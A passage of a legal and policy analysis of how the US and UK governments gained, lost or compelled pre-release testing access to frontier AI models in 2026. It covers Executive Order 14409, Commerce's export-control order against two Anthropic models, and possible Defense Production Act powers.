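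The White House did not reply to Politico or Bloomberg, and Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment to one outlet each. Anthropic seems to have complied. It had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI, saying that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that his staff did not have the model. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22 was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day.

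Asking UK AISI to test after the Americans can amount to a refusal when time is short. Suppose a developer makes a model available for testing 30 days before release and the American tests take three weeks. UK AISI then has nine days left, of which at most seven are working days. If the American tests take the full 30 days, UK AISI can't start until the model is released.

The administration changed its mind within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' account in The Straits Times, notes that neither the White House nor the two companies had immediately responded to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) adds that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately for the change, and that the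 restored access also covered Google DeepMind's models. The Telegraph's report seems to have been right, because UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. It isn't clear whether American testers still went first.

Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, while Reuters and Stan describe a request. If it was a request, the companies gave up their British testing voluntarily, at least formally. Either way, Britain had little recourse, because it had no order to contest and, as far as anyone has reported, no contract to enforce.

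### Are agreements enough?

The first argument for agreements is speed. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), the American policy writers Ball and Frazier propose a voluntary test period of two or three weeks before a model's general release. CAISI would test the model and report any serious threat to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American networks. If CISA's director judged that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could use an existing fund to help governments and private organisations find and repair weaknesses. The plan needs no new law, so the agencies could start at once.

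Ball and Frazier give two reasons why developers would take part. A company that skipped federal testing shortly before a wave of cyberattacks would get terrible press. Developers might also avoid a mandatory system later by cooperating now.

Ball and Frazier themselves think the president probably has no legal power to impose a mandatory system, so the threat of one should worry developers only if they expect Congress to act. Bad publicity is a better incentive, but it works only if the public can find out who skipped the tests. NIST's announcement of more than 40 evaluations does not name the models, so a reporter could not use it to find out which ones CAISI had missed. Secrecy can also discourage companies from joining. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that when the White House decided not to publish its framework for voluntary reviews,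 some in the industry worried that firms outside the briefings would know too little about it to join.

Trust and expert help are stronger reasons to seek access by agreement. A developer's engineers know why a tool fails to connect or why a score looks odd, and they can save the testers days of work. Under a legal order, they might supply only what the order lists. Ball and Frazier warn that this goodwill is fragile. They want CISA to handle what it learns about models as carefully as it handles private researchers' reports of software weaknesses. Otherwise, companies may conclude that cooperation leads to leaks.

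A government that prefers to ask for access could still keep a legal power to compel it in reserve. A company might be more helpful if it knew that refusing could lead to an order. But a company that expects an order may bring in its lawyers at the first meeting and put less in writing. There is too little experience with compelled testing of AI models to know which effect is larger.

The main weakness of an agreement is that a developer can walk away without penalty. When UK AISI went without access to Mythos 5.1, Anthropic faced no consequences in Britain. A defender of the voluntary system could reply that the pressure came from Washington, that diplomacy restored access within weeks, and that a British law might not have done better, since an American developer facing an order from London and a contrary request from Washington could delay its British release. That reply is fair for Britain,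 but it wouldn't apply if an American developer refused CAISI for commercial reasons, because no foreign government would be responsible for the refusal.

Developers are also less likely to refuse access than to grant it late. A developer that hands over a model a week before release complies with an agreement that promises access "before release", but leaves testers almost no time to find anything. NIST has not published how much notice each company gave, so its count of evaluations could include both thorough and hurried studies.

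Developers also do not have to act on what the testers find. NIST presents the 2026 agreements as a way of "driving voluntary product improvements", and a company that disagrees with a finding may still release its model. The Mythos Preview evaluation does not show what happens in such a disagreement, because Anthropic was already holding the model back. The difficult case would be a model that the testers consider dangerous and the company badly wants to sell. Supporters of agreements would answer that the government can still warn network operators, as Ball and Frazier propose, and that this helps even if the company changes nothing. But a warning does little if nobody outside the company can reduce the danger.

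A developer could be free to decide whether to sign an agreement but be bound by its terms after signing. Those terms might include 30 days' notice of a release and a written answer to each serious finding. Courts would struggle to set damages for a missed evaluation, so the agreement would need to name its own remedy, for instance a fixed payment or the right to announce publicly that the company had broken the agreement. Developers would probably sign fewer agreements of this kind, but those that did sign would show customers a firmer commitment than a memorandum of intentions does.

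Binding terms would also have changed the options open to Anthropic and the White House in September. If Anthropic had owed UK AISI access under an enforceable contract, it could have told the White House that a request did not excuse a breach. The administration would then have had to drop the matter or issue a formal order under a specific law. Few companies would want to give the White House that answer, which may be one reason to expect them to prefer memoranda.

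### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, a month after the reversal, President Macron hosted a meeting where political leaders and AI executives made new promises. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists rigorous evaluation standards among the points they agreed on. Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic are among the nine states and nine companies listed as signatories in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), written the day after the meeting, counts ten companies and six countries, and Britain is not one of the six.

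The developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer that now gives outside evaluators a week with a model could meet this commitment without giving them more time. The clause does not require testing before release or specify who decides what is appropriate.

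In a firmer passage, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, together with credible third-party evaluation. This could matter a good deal in countries that have such standards, but it creates none elsewhere. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. If Britain and the companies do this, outsiders will at least be able to compare evaluations, which they can't do from a total alone.

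CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared risk limits. Google and Meta did not sign, though both had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in a voluntary accord at the White House six weeks earlier. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that under this accord each company works with an independent external auditor, who assesses its internal controls and reports to a committee of its board. The accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", gives foreign governments no access.

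The United States did not sign the Paris Call either, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. If Washington again asked American developers to keep a model from British testers, the developers could comply and argue that this was consistent with "existing practices and arrangements".

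## Voluntary access under pressure: the US framework of 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, allows the government early access to a model for up to 30 days, whereas NIST's announcements specify no period. Participation is voluntary under the order. But ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had released that week, and developers have since had to consider how freely they can refuse early access.

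### Section 3, clause by clause

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which contains the rules on access, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until August 1, to create a test for deciding which models matter and a framework through which developers could submit them.

Clause (a) calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. A published benchmark would show foreign hackers which abilities the United States most fears, and a developer could train its model to score just below a published threshold. But a developer can't check a designation without knowing how the NSA measured its model, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate".

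The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a pathogen but had mediocre hacking abilities would fall outside the framework, although CAISI's agreements also cover biological and chemical risks.

Under clause (b), developers "would be able to" ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give officials access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will get it early to protect critical infrastructure. The order sets no penalty for developers that do none of these things.

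The order counts the 30 days back from the day when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". News reports often describe the 30 days as a wait before public release, but the public may wait much longer. Suppose officials receive a model on March 1, the partners receive it on March 31, and the developer gives the partners three weeks to repair their networks. The public then gets the model on April 21, after 51 days. The order sets no maximum for the partners' head start and no minimum for the government's period, so a developer that hands over a model for two days is still within "up to 30 days". An earlier draft, which Trump declined to sign, provided for 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on LessWrong.

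The framework has to set out "appropriate" requirements for the government's access. These cover confidentiality, security and "use", meaning what officials may do with the model once they have it. Limits on use matter because a model that finds weaknesses is as useful to the NSA for spying as for defending American networks. If officials broke these requirements, a developer could not sue under the order, because section 5 provides that the order creates no enforceable rights. The developer would have to rely on a separate contract or on trade secret law.

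The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face more probing questions about their models' design, training data and results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. It also says the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short.

Clause (c) states that nothing "in this section" authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. This protects developers less than it seems to, because it only prevents officials from citing section 3 as authority for a licence requirement. Section 5 expressly preserves officials' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers on June 12.

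### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer networks.

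Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of work with the US government, UK AISI and private organisations, whose testers spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

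The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as reported in Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the bypass could help make a cyber weapon work, that officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Bove (2026), *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, supports his claim that Anthropic refused, citing a Politico report that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

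Anthropic replied that the bypass had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. It later reported that several weaker models, including a competitor's, could find the same ones. If that is right, Fable gave attackers little that they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it named the models so others could repeat them, whereas the government published no evidence. Sacks's complaint that the company put its product before safety is harder to settle, because it concerns how seriously Anthropic took a warning, and a company can mishandle a warning even if the problem turns out to be minor.

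At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. He did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

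Six days later, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them against the same standard, and who would decide when access could resume. They wanted answers by June 26.

Lutnick eased the restrictions that day. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and agencies could use Mythos 5 again. The exemption also covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic, but it did not apply to Fable 5. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Commerce removed the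 controls on both models on June 30, and customers regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, after 19 days without it.

Anthropic had by then trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. The company also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI, the government's own testing centre, did hold that view of the old safeguards, its assessment gives little support for the shutdown.

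The government had more access after the dispute than before it. Anthropic promised to give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, assign engineers to help with the testing, and supply computing power for government research. Some of this continued existing work. But Lutnick cited the company's commitment to cooperate on "protocols and standards and releases" when he eased the controls, so Anthropic got the models back at least partly in exchange for these promises.

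Cooperating after the order helped Anthropic, but giving officials access before the release had not protected it. Other developers might conclude that showing a model to the government is worthwhile only if officials commit to something in return, such as giving the developer a chance to fix a reported flaw before they take action.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos. It had planned to release the model to the public straight away, but began with a small preview at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that around 20 companies were included and that the government had approved them. OpenAI described this more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list with officials would not give them a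 veto over who is on it, as requiring their approval would.

OpenAI argued in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders. The company said it accepted the delay as the best route to a wider release. The general release followed on July 9, 13 days after the preview began.

No published order required OpenAI to wait. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, treats the episode as settling whether the administration had singled out Anthropic or was adopting an industry-wide policy. The episode shows that the pressure extended beyond Anthropic, but the treatment differed. Anthropic faced criminal penalties and lost a model already on sale, while OpenAI received a request and was delayed by two weeks. OpenAI had also seen what happened to Anthropic,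 which had reportedly turned down a request.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's order depended on whether a company exports anything when a foreigner types a question into its model and gets a reply, an issue no court had decided.

His letter was an "is informed" letter, a notice from Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security telling a particular company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. This order was new in its breadth, covering every foreign national in the world.

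The order reached foreigners inside the United States through the deemed export rule in the Export Administration Regulations. Under this rule, an American engineer who shares controlled technology with a Brazilian colleague on a work visa in California is treated as having exported it to Brazil because of the colleague's nationality, even if the technology never leaves the United States.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguishes three things that Commerce might have wanted to control. Of these, the weights fit the rules best because they are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would affect only foreign employees who work with them directly and could not justify cutting off the public.

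Commerce could instead treat some of the model's answers as technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. This theory would cover ordinary users, but only when they get such an answer. To ban all foreign use on this basis, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop those answers, which was the point in dispute.

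The broadest theory, that any use of the model is an export, has the least support. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Passage by one chamber doesn't settle what existing law means, but the bill's supporters evidently thought existing law didn't adequately cover remote access.

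Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the regulations in more detail. Lutnick's letter cited the first two provisions below, and the others determine how broadly those two apply.

| Provision | What it covers | How it applies to the June 12 order |
|---|---|---|
| 15 C.F.R. § 744.22 | Exports for military-intelligence purposes by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela | The order covered foreigners from every country and identified no military-intelligence use |
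| 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1) | Interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the required notice process |
| 15 C.F.R. § 734.13 | The definition of an export, including a deemed export | A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code |
| 15 C.F.R. § 772.1 | The definition of a foreign person | It includes anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, and companies incorporated abroad |
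| 15 C.F.R. § 734.7 | An exception for widely disseminated software | Anthropic could have argued that a publicly available model qualifies |

Commerce has the most trouble with the word "release." In a 2016 rule, the department explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Fable users see its answers but not its weights or code.

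Commerce's best reply is that foreign laboratories can use access for distillation, which reveals part of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is good, though Anthropic weakened it by warning that Chinese laboratories are distilling its models. Even so, the danger comes from customers who ask huge numbers of questions, which is a reason to limit bulk use but hardly a reason to cut off ordinary foreign users, such as a nurse in Toronto who asks the model to check a spreadsheet.

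Commerce's theory also creates a problem involving the exception for widely disseminated software. If answering a question releases the model's technology, Anthropic had already released Fable's technology to a very large number of people. The exception would then be easier to invoke for Fable than for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard Law Review essay finds the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than these phrases suggest, since both doubt that remote use is an export. Rozenshtein was also writing on June 15, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and had to guess which provisions Commerce was using. By the time of the essay, it was known that Commerce had relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries. The essay finds sanctions law an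 even weaker basis, partly because Congress has barred sanctions on "informational materials", a term that might well cover a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). In *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, the company argues that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, and deprived it of a model it had a contractual right to use, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. The company also makes the "informational materials" argument.

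No ruling in the case is known, and the courts may never decide whether the order was lawful. Commerce removed the controls a week after Legion sued, and federal courts usually decline to judge an order that is no longer in force. Legion could argue that Commerce might impose the controls again at any time, and courts sometimes let a case continue for that reason. The statute also exempts export-control decisions from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so a challenger generally has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. An order that lasts less than three weeks can therefore seriously harm a company before any judge considers whether it was lawful.

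### The unpublished framework

The framework might have replaced such improvised orders with known rules. A White House official said on August 3 that it was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

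Outsiders know what the order requires the framework to cover, but not how the framework meets those requirements. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would get the details. It was unclear which trusted partners would receive early access and whether they could include foreign governments. Participants had discussed open-source models, but Axios' sources did not elaborate.

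The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. The official who spoke to Axios seemed to accept that the framework was unclassified, but said this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The administration was therefore choosing to withhold the rules. Some may contain companies' secrets or reveal how officials test for dangerous abilities, but rules on how long testers may keep a model or how a developer can contest a designation seem unlikely to help a hacker.

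Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to detect. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical case in which officials name the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, a trusted partner before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but with an unpublished list of partners, the public would have no way to find out.

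On September 1 the non-profit Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director and three other agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the framework, the names of the participating companies, and the legal authority behind the scheme (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework is apparently unclassified, so the government can't simply rely on the exemption for classified national security information. It could still claim that the document contains confidential business information or that another exemption applies.

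The framework was still secret in mid-October, when the legal publication Lawfare ran Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Conner asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had just become a practical one, because two days earlier the Telegraph had reported that the White House was dropping its request to keep new models from British testers. That request may have been based on a rule in the framework about foreign access. If the framework has no such rule, officials were making policy ad hoc.

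In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that this had changed.

### The argument that this is licensing

Commentators with different politics believe that the United States now licenses frontier models without a law. They include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, whose *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June 2 order as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". They argue that officials can stop a release and have done so, and that developers now wait for clearance.

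Officials can stop a release in practice, as Anthropic's 19 days without Fable 5 show, but their legal authority to do so is doubtful for the reasons the Harvard Law Review essay gives. Their power over use by Americans was also partly accidental, because Lutnick required a licence only for foreigners and Anthropic cut off Americans because it could not tell the two groups apart. A developer that had verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans under the same letter. It would still have lost its foreign sales and had to lock some of its own researchers out of the model, so most companies would take such a letter seriously.

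It is less clear that officials have already used this power as a licensing authority would. Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 only after the model had gone on sale, which makes the episode closer to a product recall. Officials delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 by request. There is no public case yet of a formal order to hold back a model before anyone outside the company has it. Developers may not care much about the distinction, because companies that saw what happened to Fable 5 will take a request seriously.

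The evidence that developers now wait for clearance is strongest for GPT-5.6. OpenAI wanted to release the finished model and said publicly that it disliked the process, but it waited anyway. The Center for American Progress quotes an Axios report of July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which came the next day. The evidence about other developers is more ambiguous. According to Forlini, Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but early access doesn't show that Google needed permission. Anthropic said in September that it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1, which sounds more like waiting for approval. Because the participants and covered models are secret, outsiders can't tell how many releases officials have delayed or whether any developer has gone ahead against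 their wishes.

The Center for American Progress calls the administration's conduct "a stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer. The conduct probably does contradict the disclaimer's spirit, but not its text, which applies only to section 3, because Commerce acted under export law. The administration cannot use the disclaimer to refute the charge of de facto licensing, since that charge is about what happens in practice. In practice, the disclaimer helps a developer that wants to refuse. The developer can point out that the framework gives officials no power to block its model, and make them find that power elsewhere.

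The June order's short duration is a better reason for doubt. A licensing system requires approval for every new product, whereas Commerce imposed its controls on two models from one company and removed them in less than three weeks. Rozenshtein noted in June that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on comparable models. But Commerce could send another letter in an afternoon, and Anthropic got its models back only after making promises about future ones. Because officials can renew the threat so easily, it may influence developers long after the order has ended.

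Companies also have their own reasons to cooperate. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview before any export order existed because it considered the model dangerous. It was preparing to go public in June, and Bove points out that open hostility from the administration, or the risk that officials could switch off its models at will, could have hindered this. It had also argued publicly that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a statute set out a fair and transparent process. A company with these interests might submit its models for testing even if it had nothing to fear. OpenAI's public objections to its own delay are therefore stronger evidence of pressure than Anthropic's promises, because they show a company doing something it would not have chosen.

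The description fits the events of June and July 2026 well, at least for the most capable American models, but it is uncertain how well it fits the months since. If it still fits, developers are in some ways worse off than under an ordinary licensing law, which would give them published standards, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* made a similar complaint about an informal White House request concerning Mythos. It said that officials had no specific legal authority and no concrete thresholds, and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them. The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a developer ignoring such a request over a covered model without consequences.

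## US statutes that might compel access

If a developer refused to submit a model under Executive Order 14409, officials would need a statute to compel access. Congress has not passed one for frontier AI testing, so government lawyers would have to rely on a law written for another purpose. Their chances of success would depend on what officials demanded, because a law that covers a company's documents may not cover its model. Officials might demand existing documents, such as the company's own test results, or written answers to questions. They might also demand the model's weights, or the ability to use the model themselves before release with its safeguards off.

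### Information under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War statute, gives the president broad powers to direct private industry for the national defence. Three of its seven original titles remain in force. Title I covers government orders and the distribution of goods, Title III covers loans and other financial incentives, and Title VII covers administration, including information gathering.

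Section 4555 of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Defense Production Act, lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records, premises and property, by subpoena if necessary. The president may use this power only to administer or enforce the Act, which includes studying whether American industry can support the national defence.

President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, very capable general-purpose models. Until Commerce set its own threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Companies had to report their training plans, the results of red-team tests, and who held the model weights and how they protected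 them.

The order therefore required companies to describe their weights but not to hand them over, and it gave federal staff no right to query models themselves. Section 4.2 required companies to disclose test results, although Ball and Frazier write that Biden used the Act to require model testing. In September 2024, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, and no court decided whether Title VII authorized the reporting duty.

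A bolder administration could argue that a model is property and that running it counts as inspecting it. Ball and Frazier think this would stretch a part of the Act that Congress meant for minor administrative provisions. Officials normally use the information power to find weak points in supply chains. Asking a shell manufacturer how much it can produce in a month fits that purpose, and asking a developer how many graphics chips it has probably does too. Attacking a model for three weeks to learn how it could help a hacker is much further from that purpose. Copying the weights would be even harder to call an inspection, because officials would be taking the model as well as examining it.

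### Orders for a model

Title I contains stronger powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes two of them. The first lets the government put its orders ahead of everyone else's. Agencies use it regularly, including for software, and its legality is well established. A priority order for a frontier model would move the government's requests to the front of the API queue. Testers would get faster access, but only to a product already on sale, with its usual safeguards.

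The second power lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks appropriate. The government used it to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, who found that presidents had barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. Courts have therefore had few chances to set its limits.

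A regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), lets a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless Commerce directs otherwise. An unreleased model seems to be such an item, and so does a helpful-only version that no customer can buy. If so, developers could reject the orders that would be most useful to testers.

But Commerce can override the rule, and a developer that has repeatedly given CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed may struggle to argue that it does not supply such models. It could reply that lending a model for joint research is different from selling one. That seems right for an ordinary commercial item, but no court has considered the point. The developer's lawyers might want the testing agreement to state that the company is not offering the model as a product.

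Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have read the Defense Production Act more broadly, as allowing the government to order products that a company does not ordinarily make. He thinks Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The major questions doctrine supports his view, because under it courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before they accept that a statute gives the executive a power of vast economic or political significance. Rozenshtein adds that the Supreme Court had recently used the doctrine against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. It is less of an obstacle here than it was for tariffs, because the Act is explicitly about directing the economy. It would still be a stronger objection to an order to create a new version of a model than to an order to serve the government first.

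Weights are harder to obtain under Title I. The original Act had a separate title that let the president requisition property, but Congress let it expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The government could try to get the same result by calling weights "materials" and allocating them to the NSA. A judge would probably ask why Congress needed a separate title for taking property if the allocation power already covered it.

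The president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defence, and that meeting the government's needs some other way would significantly disrupt the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). This test applies to orders that control general distribution, so an order for one model might avoid it. If the test did apply, the government would have trouble showing that a model is scarce because, unlike copper, a model can be copied without leaving less for civilian users. The computing power needed to run the model is scarce, but the government could supply its own.

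### An Act that keeps expiring

When Rozenshtein wrote in February 2026, the Act was due to expire on September 30. Congress has since extended it to December 11, 2026, through Section 2004 of the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 (Congressional Record, 2026). President Trump signed the bill on September 2, after the Senate passed it 90–6 and the House passed it 370–48 (Smith, 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*).

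Most of the Act's powers will lapse after December 11 unless Congress extends it again. They also lapsed in October and November 2025. *White House Sends Congress 'Anomalies' Requests for Stopgap Funding* (Rosenberg, 2026) reports that Congress was discussing another stopgap spending bill in late November, and that bill or another one could include an extension. The law firm Haynes Boone advises that during a lapse agencies cannot place new priority-rated contracts, though they can arguably still issue new orders under existing ones. A developer with no such contract would be safe from a Title I order until Congress extended the Act.

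The power to demand information might last longer than the power to place orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that never expire, and section 4555 is not among them. However, section 4555 lets the president keep the information power for two years after the Act ends. Officials could make a good case for demanding reports during a lapse, even though they could no longer place new orders.

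A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act (H.R. 7688), would extend the DPA to September 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use the priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A president could still declare an emergency over AI, but would have to do so publicly before sending a developer an order. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026. By mid-August, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate.

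### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in a dispute over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic was not refusing to let the government test the model.

In July 2025, Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon that prohibited using Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24, he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Amodei did not accept that language by February 27.

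Rozenshtein's analysis depends on what Hegseth was demanding. Hegseth may have wanted the same model without the contractual restrictions. The government could then argue that Claude was an existing product and that only the terms of sale would change, which fits the allocation power's broad language about conditions. Anthropic could answer that the restrictions were part of the service and that it sold Claude to nobody without them. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side was certain to win. Rozenshtein leaned slightly towards the government.

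Hegseth may instead have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government had one argument from the Act's text, which defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item. Rozenshtein doubted that courts would accept this argument, and forced retraining would also raise questions about speech rights.

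Demands for evaluation can be divided in the same way. If a developer's standard terms forbid customers to attack its safeguards, an order waiving that ban for the government would change the terms on which the developer sells an existing product. An order for a version of the model with the refusals trained out would be closer to forced retraining. But many developers already have such a "helpful-only" version for their own use, and the order would be less burdensome for them because they would not have to build one. They would still have to hand over something they do not sell.

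Bullock expected that if Hegseth issued a formal order, Anthropic would comply under protest, because disobedience is a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order. Such a case would have given other developers their first real guidance on how the Act applies to AI. But after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, Hegseth turned to a different law.

### The supply-chain designation

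On March 3 Hegseth determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed "a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The restrictions also covered defence contractors' work for the Pentagon. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because an order under the Defense Production Act would have implied that Claude was essential to the military, while the designation implied that it was too dangerous for the military to use.

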